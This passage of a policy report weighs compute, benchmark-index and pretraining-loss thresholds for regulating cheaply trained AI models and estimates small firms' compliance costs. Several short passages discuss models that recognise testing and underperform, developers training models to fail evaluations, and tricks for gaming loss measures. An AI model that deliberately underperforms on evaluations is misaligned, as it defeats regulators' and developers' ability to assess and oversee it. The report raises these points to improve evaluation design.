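DeepSeek prompted the Commission to consider changes. According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in spring 2025 that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the threshold "should be supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability". He added that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, could designate models by capability.

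Progress since then has been slow. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six outside studies on how to classify models, which the Commission's research arm published in October 2025. In an internal note from February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

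The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU has the power to cover cheaply trained models, but by early December, almost two years after R1, the Commission appears to have announced no designation of a model below the threshold and no legal act adding capability benchmarks.

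### A benchmark index as a legal threshold

One of the six studies, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), designed a benchmark trigger for the EU that combines tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one score. According to the summary in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that captures most of the variation between models. The enforcement authority would then pick a reference model to set the threshold, and would revise the approach every six months with help from an expert group.

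Frequent revisions to the threshold are essential. One suggested test is the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored almost as high as R1 on a broader sample from that collection, so an outdated threshold based on such tests would cover small firms for no good reason.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* handles ageing tests better. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can get a score from any subset of the benchmarks, so testers can add hard tests and drop easy ones without starting again. A law would have to name the subset, though, or a firm could report only the benchmarks on which its model does badly.

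If a legislature had set the threshold at 145 in late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (145.3) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (145.1) would have been covered, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (144.7) would have been exempt. Those differences are far smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The highest score rose by at most about 12 points in the year before that model's release, so the seven-point range equals at least six months of frontier progress.

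The scale can also shift when benchmarks are removed from it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses models' benchmark results to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. When Zhu removed the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the measured rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. After a correction like this, a law that covered the ten highest-scoring models would apply to nearly the same models, but one that covered every model above 145 could gain or lose several developers.

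A threshold set relative to other models, such as the score of the best public model a year earlier, is more robust. But like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, it rises as the best models improve, so dangerous models can fall out of coverage as better ones appear.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not use exam questions at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage before reinforcement learning. The calculation is:

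loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Between those two losses, the probability that a model typically gave the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

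His proposal is about when to stop, but a legislature could also use loss to decide which developers are covered. An advantage of loss is that developers can forecast it from smaller training runs and measure it before reinforcement learning or release. Using it also avoids relying on tests that a model could fail on purpose or get a perfect score on.

Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The main flaw is that it ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. His figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, set loss against Anthropic's version of the capability index:

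| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A legal threshold at a loss of 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 and exempt o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which have almost equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Missing such gains is a serious defect in a trigger meant to catch cheap models, because R1 got most of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning that added only 5 per cent to V3's cost.

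Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each laboratory uses its own code, and each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600:

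1,040 ÷ 1,300 = 0.80

1,040 ÷ 1,600 = 0.65

The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's 0.68 while the first was far from it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same passage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. A small developer would need one because it is unlikely to have a large body of private code.

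They worry more about cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any normal text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but a developer could also change the training objective or how the model splits text, and it would be unclear whether this counted as cheating. Outsiders can measure the loss of an open-weight model only if its developer publishes the version from before reinforcement learning, and some developers publish only the finished model.

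Even OpenAI's own curve is hard to interpret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster fall comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

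The two chief scientists' positions are closer than the headlines make them seem. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither proposes a rule based on loss alone, and a legislature shouldn't adopt one.

### Why capability is hard to pin down

A startup planning a $6 million training run can easily calculate how much compute it will use, but it can't calculate whether the finished model will be able to write exploits. If the duties are expensive, the startup has to raise money without knowing whether it will have to pay for them.

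Once the model exists, its score depends on the tester. Changing three settings raised GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench from 4 to 52 per cent. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and tools, can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute. The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

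chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Kimi K3 took over the British institute's simulated network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90 per cent chance in 22. A statute that covers models that "can" complete the attack therefore can't be applied until someone specifies how many attempts count. An attacker can make as many attempts as their budget allows, so a single attempt is the wrong standard for a danger test.

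Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. By early 2026, models were completing too much of METR's test suite to set an upper limit on their ability, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

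A test on which the best models already score near the maximum can't show how capable the newest model is, but it can still show that a cheap model has reached last year's danger level. Leakage is a bigger concern for a fixed threshold, because a model may have been trained on a public test's answers.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. If a low score exempts a model, one that underperforms in the test could be wrongly exempted, whether or not its developer intended it. Testers can reduce the problem by fine-tuning the model to perform as well as it can on the task, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for auditors, but this requires access to the model's parameters and more skill than running a standard benchmark.

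If duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, a developer can most easily avoid them by running no tests or by stopping after a weak first result. Martino Lena points out that providers now make decisions about testing, including when to stop, without having to disclose them. A legislature can address this by requiring tests for models that meet some easily checked condition and letting a regulator repeat them. A regulator can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI and Japan's institute did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A closed model that a company uses only internally is much harder for a regulator to test.

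None of the capability measures does well on all three of California's criteria, which favour tests that developers can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can check:

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, apart from distillation and fine-tuning | Roughly, if the developer reports its data |
| Benchmark index | No | Fairly, if the law fixes the tests and settings | Yes, for any model they can use |
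| Pretraining loss | Approximately | Only with shared test text | Only with the model from before reinforcement learning |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | No | No | Yes, with experts and enough access |
| Designation | No | For the developer, once the regulator decides | They can read the decision but not predict it |

A benchmark index is the best capability measure for screening many models because it is cheap to repeat. It can't replace an evaluation of a dangerous skill, because targeted training, such as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, can raise one skill much more than a general score.

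### Compute as the first filter

In a two-stage test, only models that a cheap filter flags undergo a full dangerous-capability evaluation, and the heaviest duties depend on the result.

Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as the filter in 2024. They argued that a filter must work early and cheaply, which rules out capability evaluations, risk estimates and, before release, user numbers. Compute meets both conditions, and a cloud company can confirm a developer's figure without learning how the model works. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify a regulator and test the model. The regulator could require some safeguards as a precaution but should lift them if the tests found no danger.

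In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that compute thresholds would select the wrong models. Her examples included Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily beat the much older BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She also argued that nobody could reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that a threshold set too high would be "decorative". Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real problems but overlooked that a threshold is meant as a filter, which need not measure risk precisely.

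Evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker's factual claims. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1-405B with about an eleventh of the compute, and Kaplan revealed that some frontier Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1 per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest typical case they knew of. But for Cursor's Composer 2, later training took three times as much compute as training the base model.

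The EU counts training done between pretraining and release, although *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the wording of Article 51 captures where reasoning models get their abilities. No threshold covers the compute used to run a model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The figures are illustrative, but a gap that large would put the second model well below every threshold.

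Hooker's alternatives have held up less well than her criticism. She recommended a threshold that moves automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, based on an index of several measures. The index was a good idea, and Epoch AI has since built something like it, but a percentile makes coverage depend on how many models are released. A law covering the top 5 per cent would apply to 10 models if developers released 200 in a year, and to 50 if hobbyists added 800 minor variants, even though nothing had become more dangerous. And if half of all new models could help someone attack a hospital, at least nine in ten of them would still be exempt. Developers also wouldn't know whether the law covered them until the year was over.

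Nobody has found a measure that matches compute for early warning. Ansari still regards compute as a useful first screen, though not a sufficient one. Heim and Koessler wrote that regulators should add other measures if compute became a worse guide to risk. It has, so it is sensible to keep compute and add a second trigger for the test.

### A 3 × 10^24 FLOP model in the two-stage test

If the only filter is a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP for about $6 million never has to examine the model. Before training begins, it can calculate from the number of parameters and tokens that it will be well below the threshold.

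Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP would catch it, along with every other training run that costs more than about $2 million, most of them harmless. A better filter would flag a model if it passes 10^25 FLOP *or* reaches a set score on a standard group of benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 is almost exactly the size of the startup's model, so real scores can show the effect. Suppose the regulator had set the line at 135 on Epoch AI's index in early 2025:

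| Model | Training compute | Compute filter (10^25 FLOP) | Score filter (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | About 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Flagged | 127.7: not flagged |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Not flagged | 136.5: flagged |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Slightly more than V3 | Not flagged | 139.3: flagged |
| Evo 2 (DNA model) | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Not flagged | No meaningful score |

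On its own, the compute filter selects the weakest of the three language models. V3 is above the score filter's cutoff by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Since the only consequence at this stage is further testing, the regulator should flag any model whose range of likely scores reaches the cutoff. Both filters miss Evo 2 because general benchmarks don't apply to it. To catch it, the law would need a separate filter for models trained on biological sequences, like the 10^23 threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

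The startup would run the benchmark test on its model after training and before release. If the model scored 120, the startup would file the result and release it. If the model scored 139, like R1, the startup would also evaluate its abilities in hacking and biology and its ability to act outside the developer's control. An open-weight developer would have to finish these evaluations before publishing the parameters. The regulator could repeat the benchmark test on any publicly available model to catch developers that skipped it.

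A flagged model would not necessarily face the heaviest duties. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, so a startup with a similar model might have passed the second stage and faced no further duties. A year later, GLM-5.3 should have failed that stage. But an evaluator who used the Japanese institute's original settings and accepted the resulting score of 4 per cent would have cleared it, even though it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The second stage therefore needs funding for evaluators who are skilled enough to distrust a low score.

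## What a capability trigger would cost a small firm

Under a two-stage test, a startup pays for the first stage every time it releases a model, and for the rest only if the first stage flags the model. The first stage is cheap. Published prices for the rest are incomplete, and there seem to be none for safeguards and security.

### Running the tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, used about 132 million output tokens to run Kimi K3 on the nine tests in its index. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for the model, so the output cost about $2,000.

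Tests can cost more when the model works as an agent, reading files, using tools and trying again after mistakes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through a whole suite of these tests at about $800, but a single run of one benchmark reached $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives a maximum of just over $2,200 for one pass through a set of software repairs that involve images. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) skipped one evaluation because of an expected cost of about $20,000.

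Capability tests cost the most on models that are expensive to run. In April 2025, one run of Cybench, a hacking test, cost an estimated $197 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 with DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Models that are cheap to train are often cheap to run, so screening should cost small developers less than the highest prices suggest.

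A single run is weak evidence, though. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent in one run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the nine-test index eight times would cost about $16,000.

A regulator could save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Predictions of the agents' exact scores became much less accurate when the software around the model changed. The shortened test would therefore suit a law based on whether a new model outranks a named reference model much better than one with a fixed passing score.

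Tests of dangerous skills need a bigger budget. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AISI, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the tasks it could handle from those that take a person about 40 minutes to those that take about four hours.

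Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* gives a blended price of $0.70 per million tokens for that open-weight model, which makes it possible to turn these budgets into dollars. For a set of 78 hacking tasks, the number in one of AISI's analyses, the most a tester could spend is:

78 tasks × 2.5 million tokens × $0.70 per million ≈ $140

78 tasks × 50 million tokens × $0.70 per million ≈ $2,700

Ten attempts at each task with the larger budget would cost up to $27,000, or about half a per cent of the cost of a $5 million training run. But that is 200 times the price of the cheapest version, and a startup that wants a reassuring result has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest one.

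### Experts and human trials

Someone has to design the tests, choose the settings and interpret the results. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that, under a strict draft of the AI Act, this work would have cost €362,500 for five extra staff over three months and €101,162 for an outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to keep the estimate low, but it assumed San Francisco salaries, which pushed the estimate up. It based the outside fee partly on other regulated industries, because academics and nonprofits were doing most AI evaluations below market price.

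Official prices for this kind of expertise are rare. A notice from DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial (2025), which buys services for two British government departments, records a £63,543 payment to SaferAI for reviewing the British institute's risk assessment methods. The contract did not include testing a model.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a biology benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of running it on a new model at a fraction of that. Some cost far more to develop, such as LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, which cost $2.9 million according to METR (2026). A startup would not have to build its own tests, but the most useful ones are partly private, and nobody seems to publish a price for access to them.

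The trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. No startup with a $5 million model could pay for that, and the results would come too late, since developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. But most of the cost was fixed. Once the organisers have recruited participants, adding another model is simple, so a shared trial makes much more sense than separate ones for each developer.

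### Paperwork

The Future Society allowed another €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system. It assigned the whole sum to one model, although a firm would set up most of the system once and then maintain it.

The official American estimate for reporting duties is low. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, and estimated that this would take up to 15 companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that several industry groups called this far too low. He then asked three language models to estimate the work as if they were compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

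Rinehart repeated the exercise for New York's original RAISE Act in an article for AEI and estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. The lower figure comes to $60,000 at $56 an hour, the rate California's economists used for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. The higher figure comes to $416,000 at $148 an hour, a typical rate for an outside cybersecurity consultant. Estimates from imaginary compliance officers are poor evidence, but the official estimate rests on little more than an analyst's judgement.

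Critics of the AI Act often cite higher figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, or 17 per cent of development costs. These estimates were based on early drafts of the Act and on applications such as hiring software, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a general-purpose model for dangerous skills.

A firm's costs also depend on how often the law requires new documents. SB 53 requires some every year and others for each model, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. If a capability trigger brought the same duties, a startup that released a new version every two months would pay for six transparency reports a year.

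### Safeguards and security

METR thinks that recent classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons, probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. If we assume that five engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, work for six months, development would cost $750,000. Classifiers also cost money to run. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an early version added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to serve its model, though newer versions are cheaper to run.

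The cost of security against theft is even harder to estimate. A firm could need a few access controls or a guarded data centre, depending on whether the law requires protection against ordinary criminals or foreign governments. If a capability trigger required "adequate security" without specifying the kind of attacker, a startup could not budget for it.

An open-weight developer may need to filter dangerous material out of its training data, as Moonshot did with hacking, but a capability trigger applies after training, when the model is tested. If a startup learns from the test that it should have filtered its data, it may have to spend another $5 million to retrain the model or give up the open release. Startups could avoid this by testing smaller or unfinished versions during training.

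### The bill next to a $5 million training run

The table converts The Future Society's figures at an assumed $1.15 to the euro.

| Item | When the firm pays | Price | Share of a $5 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, one to eight runs | Every model | $2,000–16,000 | 0.04–0.3% |
| Automated hacking tests, large budget | Every model, or only flagged ones | $2,700–27,000 | 0.05–0.5% |
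| Internal evaluation team | Each flagged model | $417,000 | 8% |
| Outside evaluation | Each flagged model | $116,000 | 2% |
| Human biology trial | Each trial | $1.9 million | 38% |
| Documentation and quality system | Mostly once | $414,000 | 8% |
| Legal reporting | Yearly, most in the first year | $60,000–416,000 | 1–8% |
| Safeguards and security | Once, then running costs | No published price | Unknown |

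The Future Society's three items add up to about $950,000, or 19 per cent of the training run. It called the same costs "negligible" because they came to 1.3 per cent of a total investment of €60.7 million, which included the purchase of chips and a year's pay for a large staff.

A firm would pay $950,000 if a test flagged its model. The venture capital firm a16z estimates that as much as 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. A startup with a $5 million run may therefore have spent up to $50 million in total, and $950,000 would be about 2 per cent of that. For a startup that can spend $20 million a year, it would be nearly 5 per cent of the budget, or about the cost of three engineers. But a firm that distils a closed model into an open-weight one for $25,000 would pay 38 times its training cost.

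A firm whose model passes the first stage avoids nearly all of this cost. If it runs both sets of automated tests and pays someone to spend a few days checking the results, it might spend $50,000, or 1 per cent of the cost of the training run.

### When an exemption is worth having

An evaluation costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. The Future Society estimates that this cost falls from 1.3 per cent of total investment for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to 0.07 per cent at 10^26. Fixed costs like these are the best economic argument for exempting small firms, because a rule that only inconveniences Google can put a startup out of business.

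William Brock and David Evans argued in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985) that lighter rules for small firms can be better than uniform ones when compliance has high fixed costs and each small firm does little damage. If a small firm can do as much damage as a large one, exempting it saves the same compliance cost but gives up much more safety.

In most industries, smaller companies can do less harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites American workplace rules, which partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. Those businesses have few workers who could be injured. But a ten-person AI company can publish a model that a million people download, and each copy works as well as it would if a large company had made it. For a closed model, harm depends partly on the number of users, so an exemption for a startup with 500 customers is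 easier to defend than one for a startup that publishes its weights.

Louis Kaplow argues in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because an exemption attracts harmful activity to them. In AI, a large company that wanted to avoid testing an open-weight model could fund a small independent lab to release it. Kaplow also shows that higher compliance costs do not always justify a wider exemption.

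#### Staying below the line

Exemptions can also lead firms to stay small. In France, many labour rules start when a company has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council and stricter procedures for large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many firms stop just below 50. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that they cost the economy 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages could not easily fall and 0.9 per cent if they could. Later research found much less bunching below 50 in payroll records than in firms' own tax returns, so some of the firms that reported 49 employees had probably under-reported their staff rather than stayed small.

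Brookings reports a similar worry about SB 53, that developers might stay just under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. The revenue threshold is unlikely to change many companies' behavior. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, a company that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales would gain from turning away business only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million. Compute is easier to adjust, because a developer chooses the amount in advance and can often make up for a slightly smaller training run with better data.

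Developers would try to stay below a capability line too, but some ways of doing so are useful. A startup that removes hacking data to avoid being covered has made a safer model, which is the law's purpose. But a startup could also run the test badly or train the model to fail it, which would not make the model safer. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion, and a badly run test fits that description well.

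### A worked comparison

Four quantities determine whether screening is worth its price. The values here are illustrative, though the table of prices makes the first two plausible.

- *s*, the cost of screening one model: $50,000
- *F*, the full cost of the duties for one model: $2 million
- *q*, the chance that a model is dangerous: 2 per cent
- *H*, the harm that the duties would avert if they applied to a dangerous model

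Suppose first that the screen never makes a mistake. The expected results for each model are:

| Rule | Cost | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt every small firm | 0 | 0 |
| Apply the full duties to every model | *F* = $2 million | *qH* |
| Screen, then apply the duties to dangerous models | *s* + *qF* = $90,000 | *qH* |

Screening averts as much harm as covering everyone, so it is better whenever it costs less:

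*s* + *qF* < *F*, or *s* < (1 − *q*)*F* = $1.96 million

A $50,000 screen passes easily. Screening is better than an exemption if it averts more harm than it costs:

*s* + *qF* < *qH*, or *H* > *F* + *s* ÷ *q* = $2 million + $2.5 million = $4.5 million

That is far below the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe, but *H* counts only the harm that the duties would prevent. If publishing a framework and filing reports prevented 1 per cent of the expected harm from a dangerous model, that expected harm would have to reach $450 million before screening paid for itself. Disclosure duties may prevent even less of the harm from open-weight models, and a better screen can't make up for ineffective duties.

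#### Adding mistakes

Real tests miss dangerous models and flag harmless ones. Let *m* be the share of dangerous models that the screen misses and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags. Screening is then better than an exemption if:

*H* > *F* + (*s* + (1 − *q*)*fF*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *m*))

If the trigger misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, the expected cost rises from $90,000 to $176,000 per model, and *H* must exceed $12.6 million. Nearly four in five flagged models would be harmless, because harmless models are much more common. A flag should therefore lead to further testing before expensive safeguards.

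| Case | Screening cost | Dangerous models | Missed | False alarms | Expected cost per model | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect screen | $50,000 | 2% | 0 | 0 | $90,000 | $4.5 million |
| Screen with mistakes | $50,000 | 2% | 30% | 5% | $176,000 | $12.6 million |
| More thorough screen | $100,000 | 2% | 15% | 5% | $232,000 | $13.6 million |
| Danger is rarer | $50,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | $52,000 | $52 million |
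| Danger is rarer, cheap screen | $2,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | $4,000 | $4 million |

The last two rows matter most for startups. If only one in a thousand small-firm models is dangerous, spending $50,000 on each model is hard to justify, but spending $2,000 on a set of general benchmarks can still be justified. The last row does not account for the errors a cheap test will make.

Missed models can also justify full coverage, which would waste money at any level of harm if the screen were perfect. With the second row's mistakes, full coverage becomes the better rule once *H* passes about $304 million, because the harm from the missed models then outweighs the savings. SecureBio makes the same point about biology, where it thinks wrongly clearing a model is much worse than a false alarm. The more thorough screen is a cheaper response than full coverage. It costs $56,000 more per model and is worth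 that once *H* passes about $19 million.

A regulator also has to decide which tests to build. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of testing, recommends dividing the money between tests of abilities close to what models can do now and tests of more severe abilities. If all the money goes to the first group, a sudden jump in ability may go unmeasured.

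### What advocates for small firms propose

a16z would set duties by revenue and regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it. Its argument is partly practical. When one company trains a base model, another fine-tunes it and a third supplies the distilled answers, it is hard to say what the result cost. A company with large revenue, on the other hand, can certainly afford lawyers. a16z objects to a Colorado proposal that exempted only firms with less than $5 million in revenue, and speaks more warmly of a $100 billion threshold in a Texas bill.

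But a16z itself describes models as cheap and remixed, which is a reason to expect companies with little revenue to have models with dangerous abilities. A $100 billion threshold would exempt most of the developers in the current debate, including some whose models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Rules on use may also be more expensive than they sound. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on them would spread compliance costs to firms throughout the economy. Rinehart gives figures for one rule of each kind. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which regulate use, could apply to between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses, and the state's economists estimated first-year costs of $835 million. The proposed federal reports from developers would have taken 5,000 hours, or $740,000 at a consultant's rate.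 The two rules address different harms, so these figures don't prove that one is better value, but thousands of the businesses paying for rules on use would be small.

Rules on use also depend on finding the user. They work for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but another prohibition would add little against a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home and is already breaking the law.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, is more sympathetic to a capability trigger. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax", but accepts that a narrow definition can miss dangerous ones. She wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. She cites Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26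 FLOP by 2030. If 200 models each owed $2 million, the total would be $400 million. If one in ten were dangerous, screening each model for $50,000, with no errors, would cut the total to $50 million, including the screening.

Her proposal would make planning hard for small firms because the definition would change regularly, and the companies with time to take part in the consultation would mostly be large. Congress could reduce both problems by fixing each version of the definition for a year and reserving places for startups in the consultation. Her wish to keep the category to a "relatively small number" of models is a more serious problem. If dangerous skills become common, a category that must stay small will leave out some models that have them.

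Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, questions whether minimum standards hurt innovation. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he argues that without them, careful companies lose to competitors that skip safety steps, and he cites New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. His argument also applies to startups, since one that pays for tests competes with others that don't. But a common standard makes competition fair only among firms that can afford to comply.

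### Ways to cut the bill

#### Government-run testing

Governments could build the tests once and let small developers use them for free. The EU has started to pay for this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing general-purpose models, with lots on subjects such as hacking and loss of control. If the resulting tests covered 100 models, the tender would cost about €91,000 per model, less than The Future Society's price for one outside evaluation.

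The consortium that won the EU lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, has also won a contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026), so the EU and the US government are already buying biology tests from the same supplier. OpenAI proposes going further and making CAISI the US government's main evaluator of frontier models, under a federal framework that would also override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

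Even a free government test can be expensive for a small firm if it is slow. A startup that spends $1 million a month would lose more by waiting a month for a test than by paying for one. A law could let the startup release its model if the government had not finished testing it within, say, 30 days, but an understaffed agency would then allow the release of models it had no time to examine.

It also makes sense for governments to pay for human trials. METR suggests running them perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks for models released in between. At $1.9 million each, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year, and no startup would need to run its own. SecureBio suggests comparing the trials with benchmark results to find cheap tests that predict real success in the laboratory. METR warns, however, that this schedule assumes a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds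 a danger, which open-weight developers can't do.

Sharing results would also lower the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying for the same evaluations because they publish only a final score. If they published the full records in a common format, a regulator could check a startup's test without repeating all of it.

#### Relying on a similar model

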